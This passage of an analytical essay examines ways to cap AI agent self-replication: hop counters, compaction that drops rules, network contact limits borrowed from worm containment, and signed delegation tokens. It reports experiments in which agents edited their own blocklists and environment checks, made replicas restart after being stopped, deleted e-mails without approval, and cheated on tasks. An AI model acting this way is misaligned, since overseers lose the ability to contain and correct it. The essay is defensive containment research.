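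The agents' instructions neither asked for these changes nor rewarded them. The outer layer of containment, which ran outside the virtual machines, held throughout.

Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* presents both episodes as examples of an agent working around unexpected failures. That is fair for the environment check, which was faulty and which a human programmer might also have changed, but less so for the blocklist, which was working as the researchers intended. The distinction may not help much with containment, because a copy that fails to start when its hop count has run out looks much the same to its parent as one that fails because of a bug.

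The environment check also shows why locking an agent's own files isn't enough. The researchers had made the first agent's code read-only through the software that ran the virtual machines. Its descendants ran without that protection on machines they had taken over, and the parents in these episodes changed their children's code, not their own.

Other episodes support the premise about diagnosis. A mistake in the test network once prevented an agent from installing software that a copy needed. The agent worked out the cause and found another way to install it, although its instructions didn't cover the problem. In two runs, agents arranged for a replica to restart after someone stopped it. The same arrangement would defeat a lifetime counter that worked by ending the program, though these agents weren't responding to a limit.

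The restrictions that agents altered were a blocklist and an environment check, not hop counters, so the claim that agents would alter a counter too is an inference, though a fairly strong one. A hop counter in the agent's code would also be a stored value that blocks something the agent is trying to do, and changing a number is no harder than changing a list.

There is also some evidence against it. The harness contained counters that gave each phase of an attack a fixed number of steps and limited repeated attempts on the same machine. The paper's account of unexpected behaviour mentions no tampering with them. Perhaps they were less of an obstacle than a hop counter, which would stop an agent whose copying was going well. An agent that used up its steps was often making little progress, and in the critical phases the harness sent it to look for another target.

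The paper doesn't give a rate for these changes. The 15 main runs produced about 300 replicas, so "several occasions" may mean that most agents left their restrictions alone. But a few exceptions can restart an outbreak. The researchers excluded one run because the agents had accidentally received administrators' passwords. After 80 hours of that run, the researchers tried to stop all the agents by hand but missed one, which started a second wave of copies.

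### Why keep such limits at all

The researchers conclude that "agent-controlled code must never be trusted to enforce its own sandbox". That is good advice for an agent built to take over machines. But they still put the blocklist and the environment check in the agent's code as additional safeguards. The environment check was meant to help prevent someone from accidentally launching the worm on a laptop or server outside the test network. Someone who starts the program by mistake has no reason to disable the check first, so it can prevent that accident even though a malicious user could remove it.

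Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper*, a 2025 security blog post, describes another limit of this kind in an experimental virus that could spread between coding agents from different companies. Text in a code repository led an agent to run a small program, which then added the text to other repositories. To avoid accidents, the author made the program ask for approval before it touched each repository. The companies had fixed the flaws the virus relied on by the time the post appeared.

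This approval step is stricter than a hop counter, because AgentHopper couldn't spread without a person's consent and could spread only as fast as that person answered. It suited the experiment because the part that did the copying was a fixed program and the author wanted the limit to work. It would offer no protection against someone who reused the design without the approval step.

A self-kept depth counter also takes only a few lines of code and needs no central server, so it works even when an agent is offline. It is a reasonable defence against runaway delegation, because the agents involved aren't trying to spread and can usually still do the task themselves when the chain stops.

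Designers can give agents less reason to remove a hop limit by setting it well above what normal work requires, so that it rarely obstructs them. But each extra generation multiplies the number of copies the limit permits, so a limit that agents almost never have a reason to remove may be too high to contain them.

A clear message may help more. If it explains that the copy limit has been reached and names a person who can raise it, the agent has a legitimate way to continue. An agent that learns only that a copy failed to start has a technical problem to solve. Fixing false alarms also matters, because an agent that has had to work around a faulty check may treat the next one as faulty too. Nobody tested either measure in the experiments above.

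When the developer controls the machine, the surest remedy is to remove the agent's write access to the counter. Embrace The Red describes agents' ability to modify their own configuration as a common design flaw that is easy to mitigate. But the limit is then network-enforced, and it may not apply to a copy on another host.

### Whether training changes the premises

Training an agent to respect limits might change whether it treats the counter as an obstacle. If it interprets its task as "make up to five copies", it has finished after the fifth, and a counter at zero doesn't block any remaining work. The agent still has its write access and its ability to diagnose a failure, which probably improves as it is trained to be a better programmer.

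Experiments by Air and colleagues suggest that training can influence whether agents replicate, but not consistently. GPT-5.4 refused the task in more than half of its runs, while Claude Opus 4 never refused. These refusals may have been objections to hacking rather than to copying. Refusing a suspicious request at the outset is also probably easier for an agent than stopping halfway through a job because its counter has reached zero.

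The Toronto worm ran on a publicly available model that the researchers didn't train further. Whatever training the model's developer had given it did not stop it from altering its restrictions. This is evidence against relying on a model's ordinary training, but it doesn't show how well training a model specifically to obey limits would work.

A direct test would compare a model trained to respect counters with an unchanged version of the same model, on a task that requires more copies than the counter permits. Some of the counters should be faulty, because an agent that has learned to fix bugs may be most likely to override a limit that looks like a bug. The test would also have to run long enough to find rare violations, since an agent that obeys its counter 99% of the time would pass most short tests. If 300 such agents each reached their limit once, there would be about three violations.

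Even very reliable training would work only for agents that run on the trained model. Someone who spreads an agent deliberately can choose a different model. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* also warns that people who control the machine running an open-weight model can bypass the model's built-in safeguards.

Training is more promising for agents that a developer runs on its own service, where the main concern is that they might start copying themselves unasked. But the training may not carry over to their children, because an agent may install a different model, as the Claude agents did with Qwen in Palisade's experiments. A Claude agent that had learned to respect a hop counter could lower it correctly and pass it on, but whether the child obeyed it would depend on how Qwen's developer had trained that model.

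## Does a self-kept counter survive many generations of copying?

Even an agent that would never tamper with its counter can accidentally lose it when making a copy. Rare accidents matter because a copy without a working counter can keep multiplying after all the others have stopped.

### Rare losses in a large lineage

Let u be the probability that a new copy lacks a working counter, because the number is missing or no longer falls. A lineage that makes N copies then produces about Nu unlimited lineages on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − u)^N. The smaller lineage in the table has about 3,280 copies, which is the total when each agent has three children and the hop limit is 7.

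| Chance of loss per copy (u) | Copies made (N) | Expected unlimited lineages (Nu) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,280 | 3.3 | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 3,280 | 0.00003 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

Some unlimited lineages will die out by chance or run out of targets. But if one survives and doubles every 50 minutes, within ten hours it will outnumber the 3,280 agents that kept their counters.

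Copying errors that raise the hop counter as often as they lower it still make the lineage larger, on average, than its designer intended. If every agent has two children, an agent with three hops left can have 14 descendants. Suppose copying errors give half of such agents two hops and the other half four. Agents in the first group can have 6 descendants each and those in the second 30, for an average of 18.

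Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, observed this kind of selection in agents' prompts. In each run, 20 agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with one whose prompt was a variation on a successful agent's. One market charged agents for every token they produced but didn't penalise wrong answers. Accuracy there fell from 37% to 10%, because working out the right answer takes tokens. In eight of ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

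The agents didn't know the payment rule and received no feedback, so they couldn't have been trying to exploit it. A hop limit means a lineage makes fewer copies, much as accuracy left these agents with fewer tokens, so selection would act against the limit even if no agent wanted to remove it. Selection would probably act more slowly than in this experiment, where a model deliberately varied every new prompt.

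### Kill switches in microbes

Genetic engineers have faced the same problem for decades. To keep engineered bacteria from surviving outside the laboratory, they add kill switches, genes that kill the cell in the wrong surroundings. *Microbiome and Human Health*, a review, describes one from 1987 in which the nutrient tryptophan kept a toxin gene switched off. Chan and colleagues built more elaborate switches in 2016. "Deadman" kills the cell unless someone supplies a particular chemical, and "Passcode" requires a particular combination of chemicals.

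These switches kill the cell if the signal disappears, but they fail if a mutation breaks the toxin gene, because the cell then no longer needs the signal. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) suggests a limit of one escaper in 100 million cells. According to *Biocontainment efficacy redefined*, combinations of methods that restrict growth have achieved one in 10 billion, but an escape rate of zero may be impossible to attain or assure. A litre of dense bacterial culture contains about a trillion cells, so it would have about 10,000 escapers at the NIH rate and 100 at the lower rate.

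Selection can also favour broken switches before any cell escapes. A switch that leaks a little toxin slows its cell's growth, so cells with a broken switch can outgrow the rest. *Genetically Modified Microorganisms*, a 2026 review, still lists leakage and escape through mutation among the weaknesses of kill switches. *Preparing synthetic biology for the world* describes a closer match to a hop counter, a set of genetic parts that can count up to three events and might one day limit a cell's life span. A mutation that broke the counter would likewise let the cell's descendants outgrow the rest.

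One remedy is redundancy. *Genetically stable CRISPR-based kill switches for engineered microbes* describes kill switches as some of the hardest genetic circuits to maintain, because selection against them is so strong. The researchers built in duplicate functions, among other measures, and their switches efficiently killed the engineered bacteria in the guts of mice.

Giving each replica a second software counter helps, but the protection weakens over generations because replicas inherit earlier losses. Suppose each of the two counters independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being lost each time a replica is copied. The chance of losing both in the same copying is one in a million. But a replica can also inherit the loss of one counter and then lose the other, so after seven generations the chance that a given replica has neither is about 1 in 20,000. If both counters are sentences in the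 same prompt, a single bad summary can remove them together.

### A limit that runs out

A gene drive is a genetic element that gets into nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of the usual half. *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* (Noble, Min and colleagues, 2019) proposed a version that stops by itself. Its elements form a chain in which D drives the inheritance of C, C drives B, and B drives A, which carries the trait the engineers want to spread.

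Nothing drives D, so when an organism with the full chain mates with a wild one, only about half of the offspring inherit D. It becomes rarer as their descendants mate with more wild organisms. Once D is gone, nothing drives C, which declines in the same way. B declines next, and then A stops spreading too. *Conservation demands safe gene drive* compares the elements to fuel that the drive uses up over the generations.

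A kill switch fails when the cell loses a working toxin gene. A daisy chain that loses an element stops sooner, and to escape its limit it would have to gain something, such as an element that drives itself. The daisy chain is therefore safer on paper, but there is much less evidence about how it performs. A 2020 review, *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines for the molecular characterisation*, still described it as theoretical. In *Daisy-chain gene drives*, Verkuijl, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied it with mathematical models, including cases in which resistance mutations or weaker drive disrupt the ideal pattern.

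The design doesn't transfer easily to software. D becomes rarer because an organism passes on only half of its genes, but an agent that copies its files passes on every file, including any key that copying was meant to use up. Making sure that each key worked only once would require something outside the agent.

### Exact copies and rewritten ones

Random error is negligible for a counter in a file that software copies and checks. Computers can copy files far more accurately than cells copy genes, and a receiver can detect damage by recalculating a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents. A 32-bit checksum misses about one random error in 4 billion. Even if one transfer in a thousand damaged the file, a bad copy would get through only about once in 4 trillion transfers, and the damage would rarely affect the counter.

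Even when copying is exact, some part of the program must lower the counter for each child, and if that part has a bug, every descendant inherits the bug.

A language model that writes its child's instructions doesn't always copy them exactly. *Self-Replicating Language Models* tested an extreme case, in which a tiny model reproduced by writing a 1,791-byte program that trained the next model to write the same program. Over three generations, 43 of 60 copies were exact. The other 17 failed to reproduce, because nearly every byte of the program was necessary.

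The experimenter then added about a thousand bytes of comments, which the program copies but never runs. One copy misspelled a word in a comment and still worked. All 20 of its children had the same misspelling, as did all 20 children of one of them. Likewise, if copying doesn't depend on a counter, an error in the counter does no harm to the copy, and later generations inherit it. An error in code that copying requires usually ends the lineage.

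Large agents don't need to reproduce this way, since they can copy their files. But *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that an agent defined by text files can change what its copies inherit just by adding to those files. An agent may also write new instructions for its child or give it a summary of the parent's work.

### What summaries leave out

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long job approaches this limit, the harness commonly has a model summarise the work so far and replaces the earlier text with the summary, a step called compaction. A counter in the earlier text survives only if the summary includes it.

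In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well compaction preserves instructions that restrict how an agent does its task. The compaction methods they tested kept only 17% of such instructions on average. GPT-5.4-mini kept anywhere from 7% to 98%, depending on the kind of conversation. In a separate test, they told an agent to suggest e-mails for deletion but not to act without approval. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted e-mails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction.

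An instruction is more likely to be lost after repeated summaries than after one. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the harness's prompt explicitly called for constraints to be included. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary and never all three, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped all three in 80% of its summaries. Some agents had already started cheating, which may have made them less likely to repeat the rules.

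In real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that the next summary dropped 6.2% of users' requests for features but 36.8% of instructions about what not to do or touch. They suspect that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. It doesn't need a hop limit for that, so summaries would probably often lose the limit too.

If an agent has three children and gives each a separate summary with a 36.8% chance of omitting the hop limit, the chance that at least one child doesn't receive the limit is about 75%. If every later generation ran the same risk, only 4% of replicas in generation seven would still have it. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the rules in the programming tasks disappeared more slowly after the first summary than a constant loss rate would predict. But the tenth summary still omitted nearly two-thirds of them, and a counter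 would need a loss rate thousands of times lower to be safe in a large lineage.

The closest thing to a counter in these experiments is a $100 limit on purchases, which *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested along with eight other rules on seven models. No model broke the limit while it was visible, but 43% of runs did after compaction. For the rules in general, violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds of compaction. Chen used very short summaries, which makes losing a rule more likely. Compaction caused no violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that the harness left unsummarised.

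### Passing a number along a chain

Instructions survive much better when agents simply relay them. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had models pass on a briefing of twelve facts six times, each time seeing only the previous version. A strong model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in every format tested. When Zeng told it to convey every fact and keep numbers word for word, it preserved 100% of the facts. A small model (1.5 billion parameters) kept between 61% and 82%.

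That accuracy may depend on telling the agents to be accurate. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined an earlier experiment in which 15 agents were told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". Without that instruction, the accuracy reported in the original experiment disappeared.

A number can also stay the same while its meaning changes. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng et al., 2025), small models translated news stories out of English and back, up to 100 times. One story began with a lorry's load destroying a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds, the story was about a bus that had received a $50,000 fine, and by the fiftieth, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation. A line reading "copy 3 of 5" could keep both numbers but lose the instruction to stop at five.

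Later relays rarely repair an error. When Zeng replaced one person's name with another partway through the chain, the wrong name was still there three relays later in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. The models had no way to determine the right name, and a replica that receives the wrong generation number usually has no way to determine the right one.

None of these relay experiments included a number that was supposed to change at every step. A counter in a prompt works only if the model copies the rule exactly and lowers the number each time. The model may lose the rule if it paraphrases, but it can't copy the whole prompt verbatim either, because then the count would never fall.

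### Counters whose loss stops the copying

Losing the counter does less damage if an agent cannot copy itself without it. *Recent advances in synthetic biosafety* describes a similar dependence in bacteria, many of which carry a toxin together with an antidote and die if they lose the antidote. The table compares software designs by whether copying can continue after the counter is lost.

| Design | If the number is lost | If the agent's own check is lost |
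|---|---|---|
| The prompt tells the agent to stop at generation four | Copying continues | Copying continues |
| The agent's program copies unless it finds a zero | Copying continues | Copying continues |
| The agent's program copies only if it finds a number above zero | Copying stops | Copying continues |
| An outside service supplies something every new copy needs, and only for a valid number | Copying stops | Copying still needs the service |

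The third design requires almost nothing more than the second, and a self-kept counter should always use it. Like the Deadman switch, it is safe against a lost signal but not against a broken mechanism. It also can't detect a wrong number that is above zero, and an agent can deliberately edit the check.

Only the fourth design fails safe in both columns. It resembles another method in *Microbiome and Human Health*, making microbes depend on a nutrient they can't produce. Such microbes may survive if the nutrient occurs in nature, just as an agent may be able to switch to another company's model.

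For agents that delegate work on their developer's own machines, the harness can keep the hop count out of the text that the model summarises. Wang and colleagues had a small model record users' restrictions in a separate list, which software attached to each summary. This preserved more than 90% of the restrictions. Chen's harness reinserted the rule word for word after every compaction, and violations fell to zero in the main tests. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) proposes signed records of restrictions, which helpers inherit and the system checks before critical actions. For a hop counter, the harness itself must also lower the number each time it starts a helper.

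The drawback of failing safe is that every accidental loss of the counter stops legitimate work. In a team of 40 agents, a loss rate of 1 in 1,000 would leave at least one helper unable to delegate in about 4% of jobs, which many developers could accept. At the loss rates measured for summaries, nearly every such team would be affected, and developers would be tempted to let the program continue when it couldn't find a counter.

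## Can a counter on each machine's connections stop an outbreak?

A replica has to contact another machine before it can copy itself there, and a network can count those contacts even if the agent keeps no counter of its own. If the network cuts a machine off after it contacts M new destinations, a replica on that machine gets at most M chances to spread. Whether this limit stops an outbreak depends on how often an attempt succeeds.

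### The limit of 1/p

Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, worked out the condition for worms that pick internet addresses at random. Suppose each infected machine makes M attempts to infect others, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. It then infects Mp others on average, so the reproduction number R is Mp. The outbreak is certain to die out if Mp is at most 1, which means

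M ≤ 1/p

To see why, let q be the chance that an outbreak starting from one machine dies out. Each attempt either fails, with probability 1 − p, or infects a machine whose own branch dies out with probability q. The outbreak ends only if every one of the M attempts either fails or starts a branch that dies out, so

q = (1 − p + pq)^M

One solution is always q = 1. On a graph, the right-hand side is a curve that bends upwards and reaches 1 at q = 1, where its slope is Mp. If that slope is at most 1, the curve stays above the straight line for q everywhere to the left, so there is no other solution and the outbreak certainly dies out. If the slope is greater than 1, the curve crosses the line at a smaller value of q, which is the actual chance of dying out. (There is one exception. If attempts never fail and each machine makes exactly one, the chain never ends.)

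Code Red chose among 2^32 addresses, or about 4.3 billion, and about 360,000 of them belonged to vulnerable machines, so the fraction of vulnerable addresses, p, was about 0.000084 and 1/p was about 11,930. The worm would have died out even if each infected machine had contacted nearly 12,000 addresses. For Slammer, a 2003 worm with about 120,000 vulnerable machines, the limit is 35,791.

The condition doesn't depend on how fast a worm spreads. At Code Red's rate of about six attempts a second, an infected machine would use up 10,000 attempts in 28 minutes. A stealthier worm might take weeks to use up the same number, but it would infect as many machines on average. This helps against AI agents, which attack much more slowly than Code Red did.

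### Simulated outbreaks and ordinary traffic

A limit just below 1/p guarantees that an outbreak ends, but a lower limit keeps it much smaller. The table gives the results of Sellke and colleagues' formula for Code Red, starting with ten infected machines.

| Limit on new destinations (M) | R | Total infected in 95% of outbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.42 | at most 27 |
| 7,500 | 0.63 | at most 50 |
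| 10,000 | 0.84 | at most 150 |

The results of 1,000 simulated outbreaks with a limit of 10,000 closely matched the formula. One simulated outbreak infected about 300 machines, compared with more than 359,000 in the real Code Red outbreak. Fewer than 30 of the simulated machines were active at any moment because the others had reached their limit.

The researchers examined 30 days of connections from 1,645 computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to find out whether such a limit would disrupt normal work. Of these computers, 97% contacted fewer than 100 different addresses. Six contacted more than 1,000, and the busiest contacted about 4,000, so a monthly limit of 5,000 would not have interrupted any of the computers.

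That record is more than twenty years old, and a single web page may now load material from dozens of servers. The record also covers only connections to machines outside the laboratory, so it doesn't show how many other computers inside it each one normally contacted. A worm spreading inside a company would mostly use internal connections.

When a machine reaches its limit, the network must disconnect it until someone has checked it thoroughly for infection. Every machine must also be checked at the end of the month, before its count returns to zero. If that check misses a replica, the replica gets another M attempts. With a limit of 10,000, a machine infected with Code Red would infect 0.84 others on average in one month but 1.68 over two months, which is enough for the outbreak to continue.

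The counters also have to cover nearly all machines. Suppose a tenth of the machines vulnerable to Code Red, or 36,000, had no counter. At six attempts a second, each of these could infect about four others without counters every day, and about 39 with them. Sellke and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme may need universal deployment to be most effective.

### Limiting speed instead

The virus throttle, which Williamson proposed in *Throttling Viruses* in 2002, limits how quickly a machine can contact new destinations but doesn't cap how many it can contact. It relies on the observation that an ordinary computer mostly reconnects to machines it has used recently, while a fast worm tries to connect to as many different machines as possible.

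*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working version of such a counter. The throttle keeps a list of five recent destinations, and connections to those go through immediately. Once the list is full, a connection to any other machine joins a queue, and the throttle releases one destination from the queue each second. A program that occasionally exceeds this rate waits briefly. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks all further connection attempts.

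The throttle worked very well against fast worms. It stopped Nimda, a worm from 2001, in a quarter of a second, after letting through one connection. It stopped a test worm that attempted 20 connections a second in 5.4 seconds, after letting through five. In a network of 16 machines without throttles, Nimda infected every machine in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines didn't slow it down. With throttles on three-quarters of them, Nimda reached only about half the network in the same time, and with throttles on all of them, it didn't spread.

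A slower worm can avoid the throttle. If Code Red had tried one new address a second, the queue would never have filled. Each infected machine could still have tried 86,400 addresses a day and infected about seven others. The throttle would have delayed the outbreak without limiting its eventual size.

A limit on how fast a machine can contact new addresses also limits the total if the machine has a fixed lifetime between checks. A machine that may contact one new address a second takes 3 hours and 19 minutes to contact 11,930, so disconnecting every machine for a check every three hours would have kept Code Red's R below 1. But that would mean checking every machine eight times a day, whereas a limit on the total requires extra checks only on machines that reach it.

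The throttle would barely affect an AI agent. An agent that scanned a block of 256 addresses at full speed would fill the queue, but at one address a second it could finish the scan in little more than four minutes. It may then spend hours attacking one of the machines it found, which requires few new connections.

### When the attacker chooses its targets

A limit on network connections would apply even to a worm that doesn't use an AI company's services, such as the one in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. But this worm's attempts succeed far more often than Code Red's did.

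In these experiments, one attempt is everything a single agent does against a single machine, which can involve hundreds of calls to its model. Attempts gained control 44% of the time. If p is 0.44, then 1/p is about 2.3, so the network would have to cut each machine off after two new destinations, a limit an ordinary computer could reach by opening one web page.

The agents started a working copy of themselves on 88% of the machines they controlled, so an attempt produced a replica about 39% of the time. That raises 1/p to 2.6, but the highest whole number of destinations below that is still two.

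Even a limit of two machines might not work, because it doesn't limit the number of attempts on each one. If an agent can try the same machine twice and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding there rises from 39% to 62%. With two machines to try, R would be about 1.25 and the lineage could keep growing. The network could count every connection instead, but a single attack may use many connections, and ordinary work with a familiar server does too.

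The 44% figure also averages over very different targets. Success rates ranged from 34% to 49% for attacks on web applications, attacks using passwords and attempts to gain administrator rights on Windows. They were 63% for attacks on network services and 72% for gaining administrator rights from an existing account, mostly on Linux. An agent that concentrated on the easiest machines would have a higher p than the average suggests.

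Agents can also avoid wasting attempts. Code Red picked addresses at random, so nearly all its attempts failed. In the Toronto experiments, each parent gave its new replica a list of remaining targets, and replicas reserved machines so that no two would attack the same one. They also shared the passwords they found, so one success could make later ones more likely. Sellke and colleagues' proof assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success and that infected machines act independently.

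The limit can still stop an outbreak even if replicas use each other's unused connections. If N machines are infected and each is allowed M connections, they can make at most MN attempts between them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, they produce an average of at most pMN new replicas, so the limit still works as long as Mp is below 1. Sharing information is more dangerous because it raises p.

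The journal version of *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* extends the scheme to worms that favor certain addresses, by limiting contacts with unused addresses. Legitimate programs have little reason to contact unused addresses, so the limit can be strict without interrupting much ordinary work. The limit is suited to stopping worms that guess addresses, but an agent working from a list of real machines would rarely contact an unused one.

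A limit on new destinations can also be too high to protect a small network. In the Toronto test network, a replica had only 32 other machines as targets, so even a limit of 100 would have left them all within its reach. To contain a worm in such a network, the operator would need a separate and much lower limit for internal connections.

### Patching and counting together

The Toronto worm's p was high partly because every machine had a planted weakness. If only a tenth of the machines on a real network have a usable weakness and the agent can't tell which ones without contacting them, p falls to a tenth of its earlier value.

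The table shows the highest limit that keeps Mp at or below 1. It compares the Toronto worm's 39% success rate with the 81% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in Palisade's tests.

| Share of machines with a usable weakness | Highest limit at 39% success | Highest limit at 81% success |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 25 | 12 |
| 1 in 100 | 258 | 123 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,582 | 1,234 |

If one machine in a hundred is weak, a monthly limit of 100 would contain either agent. It would also have left 97% of the Berkeley computers undisturbed. Better agents require lower limits, but only up to a point. Even an agent that took over every weak machine it contacted would average only one new replica per hundred machines contacted if it couldn't identify the weak ones in advance.

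Because R is the product of M and p, the effects of patching and counting multiply. Suppose a tenth of the machines are weak, the agent succeeds against 39% of those, and the limit is 50 new destinations. R is then about 1.9, and the outbreak may grow indefinitely. Either repairing half of the weak machines or halving the limit lowers R to 0.97, which guarantees that the outbreak dies out, but a lineage starting from one agent would still reach an average of about 31 agents. With both changes, R is 0.48 and the average is about two agents.

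Dividing the network into segments has a similar effect. If a firewall blocks a replica's attempt to contact another segment, the attempt counts toward the limit without producing a copy, so p falls. An agent that knows where the boundaries are can avoid these blocked attempts, but then it has fewer machines to attack.

Patching is less effective against an agent than it was against Code Red. That worm relied on one flaw in Microsoft's web server, so fixing the flaw made a machine immune to it. An agent can look for another weakness, so a patch protects a machine only if no other usable weakness remains.

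The share of weak machines can also rise suddenly. The Toronto researchers included three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The agents used public information about the flaws and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. If a newly published flaw raised the share of weak machines from 1% to 5%, the highest safe limit against the Toronto worm would fall from 258 to 51.

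An operator could lower the limit until patches are in place. Changing a number on network equipment is usually much faster than patching thousands of machines, and a strict limit is easier to tolerate for a few days than permanently. Some legitimate work would still stop, especially on servers that contact many customers. Exempting those servers would be risky, because a replica that took one over could then contact any number of machines.

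### Messages between agents

For self-replicating prompts, a network would have to count messages, recipients or shared documents instead of connections to new machines. Williamson's throttle for e-mail viruses is a precedent. It relies on a virus sending messages much faster than a person does, and to different addresses.

A prompt can spread without changing the number of messages a machine sends or who receives them. For example, an e-mail assistant that looks up old messages before writing a reply can include a prompt from one of them in a reply it would have sent anyway.

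Suppose an affected assistant writes to 30 different people in a week, and one in ten of them has an assistant that will pass the prompt on. The prompt then reaches an average of three more such assistants that week without causing any extra messages. Keeping R at or below 1 would require a limit of ten recipients for as long as the prompt remained in the mailbox. Many office workers write to more people than that in their normal work.

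Each of the possible counts has a gap that ordinary use also passes through:

| What the network counts | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | A sudden burst of mail | Text added to ordinary replies |
| New recipients | Mail to an entire address book | Spread among regular contacts |
| Changes to shared documents | One agent editing many files | One edit that hundreds of agents read |

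Counting only new recipients is the least disruptive option, but a prompt can still spread widely through regular contacts, because each of them has other regular contacts. A mailing list makes the count even less informative, since one address may deliver the text to 500 people. For shared documents, the network could count readers instead of edits, but a staff handbook may have thousands of legitimate readers.

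The network could also try to count copies of the prompt itself, but it would first have to recognise the text, which a model may have reworded. Repetition alone isn't suspicious, since an e-mail signature appears in every message its owner sends and in many of the replies. Deciding which repeated text is dangerous requires judgement, which a simple counter was supposed to make unnecessary.

Lowering p, the share of assistants that pass the text on, is more promising. In the example with 30 recipients, a fix that cut p from one in ten to one in forty would bring R down to 0.75 without restricting anyone's mail. As with worms, someone might later find a new wording that gets past the fix.

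A speed limit may be more useful against prompts than against agents, which already spread more slowly. If each assistant could write to only one new recipient an hour, and one in ten recipients passed the text on, an affected assistant would affect another through new contacts about every ten hours. That could give an administrator time to find and delete the text, although spread among regular contacts would not slow.

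## What must a network control to enforce a limit on copies?

A network that counts connections limits an agent's chances to spread, but it doesn't count copies. To count copies, it has to record when each new agent starts and which agent started it. Several recent designs keep this record for agents that delegate work, using signed permits called tokens. These designs work as long as every new agent has to present a token.

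### A depth limit that agents can't raise

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) specifies such a limit in detail. The design relies on digital signatures, which each agent makes with its own private key and anyone can check with the matching public key.

Suppose a company lets agent O use its file store and allows two levels of delegation below O.

1. The company's issuer signs a token for O. The token contains O's public key, a list of permitted actions, an expiry time, a depth of 0 and a maximum depth of 2.
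2. O writes a token for its helper A with a depth of 1 and signs it. This token contains A's public key and a fingerprint of O's own token. O doesn't need to contact the issuer.
3. A does the same for its helper D, with a depth of 2.
4. To read a file, D sends the file store all three tokens and a fresh request that it has signed.
5. The file store checks the chain before it acts. The issuer must have signed the first token, and the holder of each token must have signed the next. The depth must rise by exactly one each time without passing the maximum. The permissions, the maximum and the expiry time may shrink along the chain but never grow.

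If D signs a token for its own helper, G, the token's depth is 3, which exceeds the maximum of 2, so the file store rejects it. D can't raise the maximum to 5, because the file store compares it with the maximum in the previous token. D also can't give G a depth of 1, because only O's key can sign a valid token at that depth. The agents write these numbers, but the limit is network-enforced because the file store checks them.

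*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) counts down, so each child's remaining depth must be smaller than its parent's. A gateway between the agents and their tools checks the chain of tokens from the newest back to the original, including whether any have been revoked. Refused requests lower an agent's trust score. Under the default settings, an agent loses all its permissions after three bad outcomes in a row, so searching for gaps is risky.

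In the tests in *Bounded Agents*, 99% of the infrastructure's checks took no more than 0.24 milliseconds on an otherwise idle machine. But the checks reduced the share of tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. That drop came from a whole set of checks, including one on whether an action fits the user's task, so a depth limit alone would probably cause a much smaller drop.

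### What the signatures don't limit

D's chain identifies D's ancestors but not its siblings. The file store checks one path at a time, so A could sign a thousand tokens at depth 2 and all would pass. Suresh and Gao's tokens also contain a call budget, but the delegation rule compares each child's budget only with its parent's. Unlike a divided budget, this allows the children's budgets to add up to more than the parent's.

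A reviewer who approves or refuses each new agent may not fill this gap. Takashita's *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) models replication under review as a branching process. If each agent asks to start b others and the reviewer approves a fraction a of the requests, each agent starts ab others on average (the reproduction number). With five requests per agent, a reviewer who approves more than one in five may let the lineage grow indefinitely, even while refusing most of them. Above that rate, only a fixed limit on the total number of copies is certain to stop it.

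Someone may also use the same signed request twice. A captured request remains usable for about a minute under the clock tolerance Niyikiza recommends. The draft therefore requires services to remember which requests they have already accepted for irreversible actions. Starting a replica should count as an irreversible action.

On the mailing list where Niyikiza presented the draft, Neil (2026) pointed out that parent tokens stay valid after an agent derives a child from them. In macaroons, an older kind of token, adding a restriction removes the key to the less restricted version. Neil asked what would stop an agent from sending a parent's token back up the chain. The draft partly addresses this, because D can't use any copy it has of O's token at the file store without O's private key.

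That protection fails if an agent copies its own private key along with its other files. The copy is then indistinguishable from the original to the file store. Even a maximum depth of zero wouldn't prevent this, because neither agent has signed a new token. A host could keep the key in a security chip that signs requests but never releases the key, but a copy elsewhere could still send its requests through the original. In the main runs of *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, replicas sent their language-model requests back through their parents to the first machine. Many agents may look like one client to a service at the end of such a chain.

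A strict limit can make the record less accurate. Niyikiza warns that setting the maximum depth too low will pressure agents to reuse broad tokens instead of deriving narrower ones.

### A replica with no recorded parent

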